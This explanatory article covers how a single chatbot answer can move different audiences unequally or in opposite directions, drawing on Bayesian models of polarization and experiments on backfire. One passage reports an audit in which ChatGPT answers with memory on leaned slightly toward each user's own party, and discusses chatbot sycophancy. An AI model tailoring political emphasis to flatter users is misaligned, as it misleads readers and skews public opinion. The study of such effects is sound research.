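# How one AI answer affects the values and attitudes of different audiences

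## What it means for one answer to affect audiences differently

Many people now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini about politics, money and health, and large numbers of them ask similar questions and read similar answers. The same answer can affect these readers differently. One may change their mind a good deal, another hardly at all, and a third may move further from the conclusion the answer supports.

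Suppose someone asks a chatbot about raising the minimum wage, and it replies with four facts: a rise lifts the pay of most low-paid workers, some employers respond by hiring fewer people, economists disagree about how many jobs are lost, and prices in shops and restaurants go up a little. Three people read this answer. A warehouse worker on the minimum wage already supports a rise, the owner of a small shop opposes it, and a retired teacher has never thought about it.

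### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, with some degree of confidence. An *attitude* is how far a person favours or opposes a particular thing, such as a policy or a candidate. A *value* is a general aim, such as equality or security, that a person uses to judge many particular things. Two people can share all their values and still disagree because they differ in *value priorities*, the relative importance they give each value when making a judgment.

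The worker had assumed that nobody would lose a job, and now she thinks that some people will. Her attitude hasn't changed, because the extra pay is worth the risk to her. The shop owner already knew all four facts from running a payroll, so his beliefs stay the same. But the line about low-paid workers stays with him, and his opposition softens because, in judging this policy, he now gives equality more weight against his freedom to run the business as he likes. The teacher gains several new beliefs and a new attitude, mild support, because she has always cared about people's security and now sees that wage law affects it. None of the three has gained or lost a value.

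An observer could easily misread why the shop owner's attitude changed. Suppose he scores the rise at +5 for equality and −10 for his freedom to run the shop, and gives these aims weights of 0.4 and 0.6. His attitude is then 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4. If the answer leads him to swap the weights, his attitude becomes 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. If he instead keeps his old weights but learns that the burden on his shop would be half what he feared, his attitude becomes 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5, which is also −1. A survey that measured only his support for the rise would show the same three-point shift in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell whether his priorities had changed or he had learned something about the burden.

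### What counts as an effect

To say that an answer changed somebody's attitude is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the answer, and nobody can observe both for the same person. Researchers get round this with groups. They take many workers, let chance decide which of them read the answer, and then ask all of them the same question. Because only chance separates the readers from the rest, the two sets should be alike in everything else, give or take some luck of the draw. The *subgroup effect* for workers is the difference:

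effect for workers = average among workers who got the answer − average among workers who did not

The same subtraction among shop owners gives the effect for owners.

Surveying only the people who read an answer, before and after they read it, can mislead because opinions also change for other reasons. Suppose that support for the rise among workers who read the answer goes from 60 to 66 on a scale of 0 to 100. If a union ran a campaign that week, and support among workers who did not read the answer went from 60 to 64, then the answer's effect is 2 points, not 6. Surveying only readers can also miss an effect. If owners who read the answer stay at 40 while other owners, alarmed by the campaign, drop to 37, then the answer's effect is 3 points even though the readers' support did not change.

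Chance can also make an answer seem to affect audiences differently when it doesn't. People who give an extreme reply one day tend to give a milder one the next, because extreme replies are partly due to chance. In a before-and-after study, the firmest opponents of the rise will therefore look persuaded and its firmest supporters will look put off, even if the answer affected neither group.

Researchers also have to choose the *baseline*, the situation against which they measure an answer's effect, such as getting no answer or doing a web search. An answer that shifts opinion by 5 points compared with no answer may not shift it at all compared with a web search that turns up the same facts.

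Even in a well-run experiment, a subgroup effect is an average, so an effect of zero among owners could mean that no owner's score changed, or that some scores rose and others fell by amounts that cancelled out. The experiment also randomly assigns who reads the answer but not who owns a shop, so if owners react less than workers, the reason could be their age, income or politics rather than owning a shop.

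### Five outcomes for two groups

The table below uses invented numbers for average support on the same scale. Without the answer, average support is 60 among workers and 40 among owners. Each row covers a different hypothetical version of the answer, and the change it causes is in brackets.

| Outcome | The evidence in the answer favours | Workers | Owners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | – | 60 | 40 | 20 |
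| Equal movement | the rise | 65 (+5) | 45 (+5) | 20 |
| Unequal movement in one direction | the rise | 68 (+8) | 42 (+2) | 26 |
| Convergence | neither side | 56 (−4) | 44 (+4) | 12 |
| Divergence | neither side | 64 (+4) | 36 (−4) | 28 |
| Backfire in one group only | the rise | 64 (+4) | 36 (−4) | 28 |

If the groups are the same size, the overall average rises by 5 points under both equal and unequal movement, and it does not change in the other three cases. Someone who looked only at that average could not tell equal movement from unequal movement, or tell the other three cases apart.

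When different groups move in the same direction, this is usually called *parallel updating*. In the strong sense of the term, they also move by similar amounts. Unequal movement counts only in the loose sense, and here it leaves the groups 6 points further apart even though each group, on average, moved towards the rise. A wider gap between groups therefore doesn't prove that anyone moved against the evidence.

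Divergence and backfire have the same numbers in the table because the numbers alone cannot distinguish them. *Backfire* means that a person or group moves away from the conclusion that the information supports, so it depends on what the answer contained as well as on how attitudes changed. If the evidence is mixed, owners who become more opposed may have given more weight to the job losses than to the pay rises. It is backfire if the evidence favours the rise and they become more opposed anyway. *Belief polarization* is narrower than divergence. It means that people with opposing beliefs each grow more confident in them after seeing the same evidence, and it concerns what they take to be true, whatever happens to their attitudes.

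The last column of the table is the *group gap*, the difference between the average opinions of two groups. It is easy to confuse with *spread*, which is how widely opinions vary across a whole population. Researchers usually give spread as a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a person's opinion from the average. For two groups of equal size, with the same standard deviation *s* inside each, the two quantities fit together like this:

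spread² = *s*² + (gap ÷ 2)²

With a gap of 20 and an *s* of 20, the spread is 22.4. If the gap widens to 28 while each group becomes more uniform, so that *s* falls to 17, the spread falls slightly to 22.0 even though workers and owners are further apart. If the gap instead stays at 20 while opinions scatter inside both groups until *s* reaches 25, the spread rises to 26.9, and both subgroup effects can be exactly zero. Asking whether the answer polarized people therefore combines at least two questions, whether the groups moved apart and whether opinions became more spread out overall, and these can have opposite answers.

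### How many people read such answers

These effects matter mainly when an answer has far more than a few hundred readers. A shift of one or two points is too small for any individual to notice, but across a large public it can decide which side of a close question has the majority. Friends, newspapers and teachers lean in different ways, so some of their influence cancels out. Less of it cancels out when one system gives everybody the same emphasis.

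*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter do so every day. Around four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% to get news. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate (49% and 50%, counting independents who lean towards a party), but use varies widely by age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over.

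Because of that age difference, an answer that affects all its readers equally can still shift opinion more in one age group than another. If an answer moved every reader by 3 points and every chatbot user read it, average opinion would shift by about 2 points among all adults under 30 and by 0.7 points among all those over 65, because fewer older people use chatbots.

It is much less clear how many people use chatbots for politics in particular. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University study, puts the share of US adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on how the question is asked.

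The 8% comes from a narrow question. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, which asked whether people were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The question counted only people using chatbots for those elections at about that time. The 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two US civic organisations. The Princeton researchers describe it as the share who have used AI for election-related information, which would include any past use and perhaps any AI tool.

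The figure also rises when the question covers politics in general rather than one election. The polling firm Verasight, in *Views on AI in elections* (2026), found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who do so at least occasionally. The share depends heavily on how often people must use chatbots to be counted. Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, from a survey in September 2025, found that 47% of adults used these systems for politics at all: 14% several times a week, 10% once a week, 9% one to three times a month and 14% less than once a month. Only 24% therefore did so at least weekly. The share who get news from chatbots varies in the same way. According to Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 35% of adults did so at least rarely in August 2026,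 15% at least sometimes and 3% often.

Surveys also differ in whom they count and whether they ask about plans or behavior. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, reports a May 2026 survey in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Pew's October survey, 15% of chatbot users already used them for election information, which amounts to 8% of all U.S. adults, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

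The 8% figure probably understates how many people AI answers could influence, because people also see AI answers without going to a chatbot. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, and 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). A voter who looks up a candidate and reads the summary has read an AI answer about the election, yet could truthfully tell Pew that they had not used a chatbot for that purpose. The 8% is a fair estimate, though, of how many people deliberately consult a chatbot during a campaign. Most of them wanted ordinary information. According to the Fingerlakes1.com report, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across. Still, 40% sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

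### When the answer is not quite the same

The worker and the shop owner may get different wording even if they type the same question. Many chatbots draw on a user's earlier conversations, and they are prone to *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users, flattering them or supplying arguments for what they already think.

The Algorithms+Elections Project measured how much answers differ in this way. In the four days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked it the same political questions from their own accounts, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The researchers needed the repeats to measure how much answers vary when nothing has changed, because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from Democratic to Republican,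 without knowing which answers had used memory.

In preliminary results, answers with memory on moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift of less than a tenth of a point on the scale. The shift came from what the answers emphasised; only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. The audit doesn't show whether this is sycophancy or a by-product of fitting answers to what a user usually asks about, but either would make subgroup effects harder to measure. If workers' and owners' views diverge after they ask a chatbot about the minimum wage, they may have reacted differently to the same text or read slightly different texts. An experiment that gives everyone the same answer can detect only the difference in reaction.

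## How the same information can move people unequally or in opposite directions

Careless or self-serving thinking explains some of the differences in how readers react to the same answer. But readers can also end up further apart when they reason flawlessly, following Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising confidence based on evidence.

### One piece of evidence, three starting points

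The rule is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A confidence of 75% is odds of 3. In this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that raising the minimum wage would eliminate hardly any jobs, and a chatbot's answer describes a study that found no job losses. If a study has a 60% chance of finding this when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3. The shop owner starts out 10% confident in the claim, the retired teacher 50% and the warehouse worker 90%.

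| Reader | Confidence before | Confidence after | Change in percentage points | Odds before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | 10% | 25% | +15 | 1/9, then 1/3 |
| Teacher | 50% | 75% | +25 | 1, then 3 |
| Worker | 90% | 96% | +6 | 9, then 27 |

Whether the answer affected all three readers equally depends on the scale. Everyone's odds tripled, so in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) they all moved by the same amount, about 1.1. In percentage points, the teacher moved about four times as far as the worker. The owner's confidence grew by the largest factor, 2.5. Log-odds are useful for judging whether readers gave the evidence the same weight, while percentage points show how far a population's average confidence has shifted.

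The gap between the owner and the teacher grew from 40 points to 50, while the gap between the teacher and the worker shrank from 40 to 21.

In opinion polls, too, the difference between two groups' responses can depend on how change is measured. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019), a draft book on political persuasion, gives the example of George W. Bush's approval ratings after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Approval rose from 30% to 81% among Democrats and from 88% to 98% among Republicans, whose approval had little room left to rise. The increase was 51 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, but the odds of approving grew about tenfold among Democrats and sevenfold among Republicans, a much smaller difference.

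Coppock also distinguishes a person's underlying attitude from their survey response. If an AI answer strengthens the teacher's and the worker's support equally, the teacher may move from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale while the worker, who was already at 7, stays there. The survey would then show an unequal effect even though the underlying effects were equal.

Some differences remain on any scale because people can disagree about how strong the evidence is. In one of Coppock's invented examples, a climate sceptic thinks scientists would almost certainly report warming whether or not it was real. He puts the chance of such a report at 99% if climate change is real and 98% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1, and a report raises his confidence that climate change is real only from 1% to 1.01%. Real people also tend to adjust their beliefs less than the formula requires.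 In the classic laboratory tests that Coppock reviews, people guessed which of two urns a series of coloured balls came from, and they consistently changed their minds too little.

### When the same evidence pushes people apart

So long as everyone's likelihood ratio is above 1, everyone becomes more confident. Two people can move in opposite directions only if the evidence counts in favour of the claim for one of them and against it for the other. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, call this *contrary updating* and define it for two people, A and B, who see the same data D about a hypothesis H:

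[P_A(H | D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H | D) − P_B(H)] < 0

Each bracket is one person's confidence after seeing the data minus their confidence before. The product is negative only when one person's confidence rises and the other's falls. Contrary updating therefore includes both convergence and divergence. Belief polarization is divergence between two people who started on opposite sides.

Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. They also agree about what it takes to be good at chess. But Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

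In another example, two doctors disagree about whether a patient has Disease 1 or Disease 2. A test shows high cholesterol, and each becomes more confident in their original diagnosis. This can happen if how to interpret the result depends on the patient's blood sugar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both doctors agree the chance of high cholesterol is 80% if the patient has Disease 1 with low blood sugar or Disease 2 with high blood sugar, and 20% otherwise. Dr A is 70% confident in Disease 1 and 90% confident that the patient's blood sugar is low. For her, high cholesterol is about 2.8 times as likely under Disease 1 as under Disease 2 (0.74 ÷ 0.26), so her confidence in Disease 1 rises to 87%. Dr B is 30% confident in Disease 1 and 10% confident that the blood sugar is low. For him, high cholesterol is about 2.8 times as likely under Disease 2 as under Disease 1, so his confidence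 in Disease 1 falls to 13%.

To find out when this is possible, Jern and colleagues used Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each factor to whatever depends on it. They compared eight networks, each containing a hypothesis, some data and at most one other factor. The two people had to agree on the arrows and the probabilities attached to them, and could differ only in their initial confidence about the factors that no arrow points to.

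In five of the eight networks, every route from a starting factor to the data runs through the hypothesis. Two people might disagree about whether local employers have profits to spare, and therefore about whether a wage rise would eliminate jobs. But if they agree on how likely a study is to find losses when jobs really do disappear, and when they don't, a given finding has the same likelihood ratio for both, so they must move in the same direction. In the other three networks, some route reaches the data without passing through the hypothesis, as the one from blood sugar does in the doctors' case. People who disagree about that factor can then also disagree about what the data mean.

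Three of the networks allow people with opposing views to diverge rationally after seeing the same evidence. The same three allow them to converge, as long as convergence means movement in opposite directions, and the other five rule out both. This doesn't support the view, once held by many psychologists, that convergence is sometimes rational but divergence never is. When the researchers filled the three networks with random probabilities, between about 5% and 12% of the trials still produced divergence.

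### A second look at the death penalty study

In a famous 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime and reported moving further apart. Many psychologists took this as clear evidence of irrationality. Jern and colleagues used the networks to give two other explanations.

In one model, people think their own view differs from the expert consensus, and researchers' biases distort studies when the consensus is wrong. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but she thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. If she is right about both, the experts are wrong, and a study is equally likely to find that it deters crime or that it doesn't. If the death penalty does not deter crime and the experts know it, nine studies in ten should find that it doesn't. Alice therefore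 treats two conflicting studies, one on each side, as evidence for deterrence. With the paper's probabilities, seeing them raises her confidence from 80% to about 88%, while Bob, whose starting beliefs are the reverse of hers, falls from 20% to about 12%.

The other explanation assumes that people consider a range of possible effects, from very weak to very strong, although the experimenters asked only whether the death penalty works. Alice thinks a very strong effect is likely and a very weak one unlikely. When one study finds a very strong effect and another finds a very weak one, she has reason to treat the weak result as a fluke. Her confidence that the death penalty works rises to about 85%.

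Nobody knows whether the participants made either assumption, and the researchers don't claim that they did. Their models also don't fit one detail of the data. Under the models, supporters who read the favourable study first should have lost some confidence in deterrence after reading the unfavourable one, but they gained a little. Still, the experiment cannot show that people reasoned badly unless it rules out such assumptions.

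For that reason, Jern and colleagues ran their own experiment and supplied the background beliefs themselves. They recruited 417 people online and showed them a chart of how often each of four made-up diseases had occurred in patients with the same symptoms. The diseases fell into two classes, and the chart showed that one class was more common. Participants said which class they thought a patient's disease belonged to and how sure they were, then saw two contradictory test results and answered again.

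For some participants, one test pointed to a common disease in the favoured class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. Bayes' rule implies that they should dismiss the rare disease as a testing error and become more certain of the favoured class. Other participants saw results that should have made them less certain, and a control group saw results that should have cancelled out. The researchers also asked some participants which test was more likely to be accurate. Among these people, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% of the control group, and 63% became less certain when they should have, compared with 39% of the control group.

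So changing what people believed beforehand changed which way they moved, as the theory predicted. But many participants did not fit this pattern. Among those who were predicted to become more certain and did not get the question about accuracy, the most common response, at 40%, was to become less certain. Jern and colleagues call the support for their theory "qualified". The experiment also used imaginary diseases that nobody cared about, so it shows that people can diverge for these reasons, but not that political opponents do.

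### Can people foresee which way they will move?

In all these models, people cannot predict their own shift, which the philosopher Kevin Dorst regards as a serious gap. Before the cholesterol test, Dr A knows that a high result would raise her confidence in Disease 1 from 70% to 87% and a normal one would lower it to 45%. She puts the chance of a high result at about 60%, so her expected confidence after the test is 0.6 × 87 + 0.4 × 45, or about 70%, the same as before it. Any standard Bayesian's present confidence must likewise equal the average of the confidences they might end up with, each weighted by how likely it is. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*.

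Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that real people can often predict which way their opinions will move. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a certain philosophical distinction, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no view on it, but he could have predicted the view he would come to hold at either place. Choosing a university gave him no evidence about the distinction, so a standard Bayesian in his position could not have expected to move either way.

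Dorst's alternative relies on *ambiguous evidence*, meaning evidence that leaves a person rationally unsure how to respond to it. In his example, Haley has a few seconds to decide whether a string such as P_A_ET can be completed to make an English word. A coin toss decided beforehand whether she would get a string that can be completed (heads) or one that can't (tails). If she sees "planet", she knows she should be certain that the string can be completed. If she finds no word, she can't tell whether there is none or whether she is missing something obvious.

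In Dorst's model, there is no word half the time, and her confidence in heads should fall to 1/3. A quarter of the time she finds a word, so her confidence should rise to 1. In the remaining quarter there is a word that she misses, but the letters look promising, so her confidence should rise to 2/3. Her average confidence after searching is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3, or about 58%. She started at 50%, so she can expect the search to raise her confidence in heads, even though she also expects it to make her beliefs more accurate.

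When Dorst tested this on people, those shown a solvable puzzle whenever a coin landed heads ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7%, while those shown one whenever it landed tails ended at 36.3%. The gap was much smaller among people who instead saw marbles drawn from an urn, where it was clear how to interpret each draw.

Dorst needs a weaker standard of rationality to show that Haley can confidently predict how her opinion will change, rather than just expect an average shift of eight points. If she does many such puzzles, her average confidence in heads should settle near 58%, which makes her nearly certain that more than half the coins landed heads. She could have foreseen this at the start, when she put the chance of that at 50%. Dorst proves that this cannot happen if each step must be expected to improve her accuracy about everything. It can happen if she is allowed to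 forget details she has no reason to care about, such as the letters in earlier puzzles.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects even the modest version. It argues that Haley could assign a probability in advance to every combination of what she might notice and whether there is a word, which would remove both the ambiguity and the predictable shift. On this view, anyone who can foresee where their beliefs will drift has made a mistake. A commenter adds that if Haley expects to be 52% confident in heads, someone could buy a bet on heads from her now for 50 cents, along with the right to buy a bet on tails from her for 48 cents after the search. Together the two bets would cost 98 cents and guarantee a dollar. However, this trick requires Haley to fix the second price in advance, whereas Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit her covers bets she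 accepts at the time, based on what she then believes.

Philosophers disagree about this too. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow argues that nobody can deliberately run an inquiry that they expect to favour one conclusion, and he takes this to support the view that people can always tell what their evidence is. If he is right, Haley cannot rationally be uncertain about what she has noticed.

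The disagreement is mainly over the word "rational". Even according to the forum post, people's beliefs may drift predictably in practice, because nobody can keep track of every probability. For a chatbot's readers, this drift matters more than whether it is called rational. An answer that makes the strengths of one side's case easy to recognise and the other side's hard to judge could move people steadily in one direction without containing any false sentences.

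### How linked beliefs form factions

Evidence about one question usually bears on others, so a set of opinions can shift together. Freeborn (*Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, 2024) simulated populations of perfect Bayesians who saw identical evidence and agreed on how their beliefs were connected. They differed only in their initial confidence.

In one simulation, 40 of these imaginary people had views on whether the air pressure was low and whether a barometer was reliable or systematically wrong. The two views were unrelated at first. Then everyone received the same 20 pieces of evidence about what the barometer showed. If the barometer indicates low pressure, people who trust it conclude that the pressure is low, and people who already thought the pressure was low come to trust it more. People who doubt both come to doubt both more. The population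 split into two camps, and a person's view of the air pressure now predicted their view of the barometer. When Freeborn added beliefs about the type of barometer, 60 people formed four camps.

He also proved that, under these assumptions, a rational person should never expect a population's beliefs to scatter in all directions at once. If people's views on the separate questions move further apart overall, the views should also become more tightly linked. This holds on average, but surprising evidence can still break the pattern. The model leaves out friendship, party loyalty and trust between people, all of which probably matter in real politics. Still, it implies that analysing a survey one question at a time could miss much of an answer's effect. For example, the spread of opinion about job losses and about shop prices might hardly change, even as people's views on one became a better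 predictor of their views on the other.

### Agreeing on the facts and moving apart anyway

In the examples so far, people moved apart because they disagreed about a fact, such as the patient's blood sugar or the colour of Smith's pieces. Attitudes can also move apart when people agree on the facts. Suppose two readers know nothing about a proposed wage rise, and an answer convinces both that it would bring a gain of 5 for equality and a loss of 4 for employers' freedom. One reader gives equality a weight of 0.8 and freedom a weight of 0.2, while the other reverses these weights.

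first reader: 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 4 = +3.2

second reader: 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 4 = −2.2

Both readers believed the whole answer and now hold identical beliefs about the policy, but one has moved towards it and the other away from it. Anyone who gives equality a weight above 4/9 will move towards the policy. If the two kinds of reader are equally common, average support rises by half a point, while the gap between them grows by 5.4 points. This is not backfire, since the answer favours neither side. More facts about the same gain and cost would not bring the readers together.

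What people already knew also matters. If both readers had already taken the cost into account and only the gain was new to them, they would move by +4 and +1. So the same two readers can move in opposite directions after one answer and in the same direction after another, depending on which facts are new to them.

In an experiment by Munro and Ditto, which Jern and colleagues describe, people read one study that supported common stereotypes about gay people and another that contradicted them. Their general attitudes toward gay people diverged, but their beliefs about how gay people behave did not. Different value priorities could explain this, but so could other things, such as a wish to defend an attitude they already held.

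### Motivated reasoning as the rival account

That wish is central to the theory of *motivated reasoning*, which holds that people's goals shape how they look for and judge information. Political scientists usually distinguish the goal of reaching the right conclusion (an accuracy goal) from the goal of reaching a welcome one (a directional goal). A shop owner with a directional goal might search the chatbot's answer for weaknesses because he would hate it to be true.

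People rate evidence against their views as weaker, spend more effort criticising it and prefer to read things they agree with. Coppock accepts all three findings but shows that a Bayesian with no preference about the answer could behave the same way. Suppose a climate sceptic thinks that 5% of studies are good, that a good study has a 1% chance of finding that climate change is real, and that a bad one has a 95% chance. By Bayes' rule, he should put the chance that a study is good at about 0.05% if it finds that climate change is real, and at 51% if it finds the opposite. It therefore makes sense for him to spend his time criticising the first study. His starting beliefs are badly wrong, but he need not *want* anything to be true. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, who made the best-known case for motivated reasoning in 1990, admitted that critics could explain all the earlier evidence for it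 this way.

The Bayesian account is just as hard to refute, because some likelihood ratio would justify any change of mind, in either direction. Theorists can make the account testable by restricting those ratios, for instance with the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. For a claim that is either true or false, Coppock takes this to mean that nobody treats evidence for the claim as more probable if the claim is false. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) cites a proof that one form of polarization is impossible under this property, and traces much of the conflict between theorists to their different definitions of polarization. But an experiment that found people moving the wrong way would refute only the restricted account, since somebody could still reply that those people read the evidence differently.

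If people became more confident in a belief whatever the evidence showed, that would count against any standard Bayesian account. Jern and colleagues imagine a gambler who grows more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. If every possible result would raise his confidence, the martingale property implies that it should have been higher already. To look for this pattern among opponents of a wage rise, researchers could tell them that they will read one of two answers, chosen at random, one reporting that jobs were lost and the other that they weren't. If both answers made the opponents more confident that jobs would be lost, compared with similar people who read neither, Bayes' rule could not explain it. Participants need to know about both answers beforehand, because a Bayesian who expected some third answer could be moved the same way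 by either of these.

Researchers could also ask people in advance how likely a given finding would be if a claim were true and if it were false, then check whether their beliefs change as Bayes' rule predicts from those answers. Coppock describes a language experiment by Frank and Goodman that came close to this. Separate groups supplied the starting beliefs, the likelihoods and the final beliefs, which together fitted Bayes' rule almost exactly. If someone called a finding strong evidence beforehand but dismissed it as worthless once it proved unwelcome, that would suggest motivated reasoning. A good fit would be less conclusive, because people's wishes may have shaped their likelihood estimates before researchers asked for them.

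The most direct test of whether people favor conclusions they welcome would change what they want to be true without changing their beliefs. In 2019, Coppock knew of no study that had done this. Researchers have found that paying people to answer factual questions about politics correctly makes their answers more accurate. That might be because the money makes people less inclined to favor the answers they want to be true, or because it makes them try harder.

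## What experiments on polarization and backfire found

Under Bayes' rule, the views of people who read the same answer can converge, diverge or barely change, so only experiments can show how often each happens. For about thirty years, the best-known experiments suggested that unwelcome evidence often strengthens people's existing views. Larger experiments with control groups have mostly found that people on both sides shift their views slightly towards the evidence.

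### The 1979 death penalty experiment

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. For each study, they saw the result first, then the details, criticisms and the researchers' replies. They rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far their views had changed. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty on average, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

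Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that supporters and opponents of the death penalty at first moved in the same direction. Both groups said they had become more favourable to it after seeing only the card that reported deterrence, and less favourable after seeing only the other card. They diverged once they had read the details and criticisms.

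All these figures are the students' own estimates of how much their opinions had changed, so they depend on the students remembering what they thought earlier. Someone who has just spent time finding fault with the other side's study may feel more convinced even if their opinion hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for people's opinions before and after and calculating the difference. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in the changes people reported, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication of the experiment has found it in before-and-after measurements.

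The experiment also had no control group. All 48 students read both studies, so nobody knows how their views would have changed without reading them. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that moderate people occasionally became more extreme after reading mixed evidence. Its data suggested that thinking about the topic was enough to cause this.

### Corrections that seemed to backfire

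In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, and randomly assigned some students to articles that also included a correction. In the first experiment, with 130 students in 2005, a quotation from President Bush implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion. The correction described an official report that concluded Iraq had no stockpiles. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction believed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who saw one. Among the other students, the correction worked, as 22% believed this without it and 13% with it.

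Nyhan and Reifler thought that people who dislike a correction argue against it in their heads, and that if they argue hard enough, they end up with more reasons in mind for their old belief than they had before.

In 2006 they tested three corrections on 197 students. The first rebutted the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, and it backfired among conservatives. Of the conservatives who saw it, 67% believed the claim, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The second was about stem cell research, where the researchers expected liberals to hold the mistaken belief. It worked for centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals. The third was a new version of the Iraq correction, and this time it made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The researchers suggested several reasons for the change, including the simpler wording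 of the question and the Bush administration's retreat from the weapons argument.

Backfire appeared twice in four tests, both times in small groups. With only 33 conservatives, the margin of error on the 32-point difference is more than 30 points. The paper's main analysis used every student's answer on a five-point scale and gave a firmer result, but it still relied on a few dozen conservatives at one university.

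### Testing many more issues

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried similar corrections on far more people. In an early version of their work, described by the journalism institute Poynter (2016), 8,100 people saw corrections to politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about weapons in Iraq backfired, and it stopped backfiring when the researchers worded it more simply. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), the full version, tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people in five experiments and concluded that none of the corrections could trigger backfire.

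The blog post *The backfire effect is elusive* (Mind Hacks, 2018) breaks down the results by ideology. Corrections produced a statistically clear shift towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. On the remaining issues, each group showed no clear shift in either direction.

These experiments measured only beliefs, and some of the remaining evidence for backfire concerns behaviour. Guess and Coppock cite an experiment in which correcting vaccine myths made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a second study replicated the result. But such results are rare enough that advice to fact-checkers has changed. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* describes backfire as occasional and advises against withholding corrections for fear of it.

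### How measurement error can look like backfire

Suppose a quarter of people give a higher score when they answer the same survey question a second time, because they are unsure or careless. If a researcher gives them a correction that has no effect and counts everyone whose score rose, the correction will seem to have backfired for a quarter of them. A control group that answers twice with no correction would reveal the mistake, since a quarter of its scores would rise too.

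Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) used a control group in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*. They found that belief seemed to rise after a correction more often when a question was less reliable, meaning that people were less likely to give the same answer when asked again.

Swire-Thompson had raised this problem in a 2020 review with Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer. According to *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study that discusses the review, most studies reporting backfire had measured each outcome with a single question. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces random errors because they partly cancel out. With four equally noisy questions whose errors are unrelated, the typical error is half as large as with one. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and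 Lazer also warned that participants may guess what researchers expect and answer accordingly.

As far as Swire-Thompson and colleagues know, researchers have found backfire against corrections that challenge people's worldviews only by analysing subgroups, and the type of subgroup has varied between studies. Random errors can noticeably shift the average of a small subgroup, much more than that of a large group. Someone who compares 20 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold should also expect about one to show a "significant" effect by chance alone.

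### Repeating the death penalty study with random assignment

Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 experiment online with lightly updated versions of the original study descriptions. They recruited supporters and opponents of the death penalty and randomly assigned each person one of six pairs of studies. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the corrected number of participants as 686. Each study found that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that there was no clear pattern.

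One of the six pairs had a study on each side, as in 1979, and 118 people read that pair. The table compares their average ratings with the original students' ratings on the same −8 to 8 scales.

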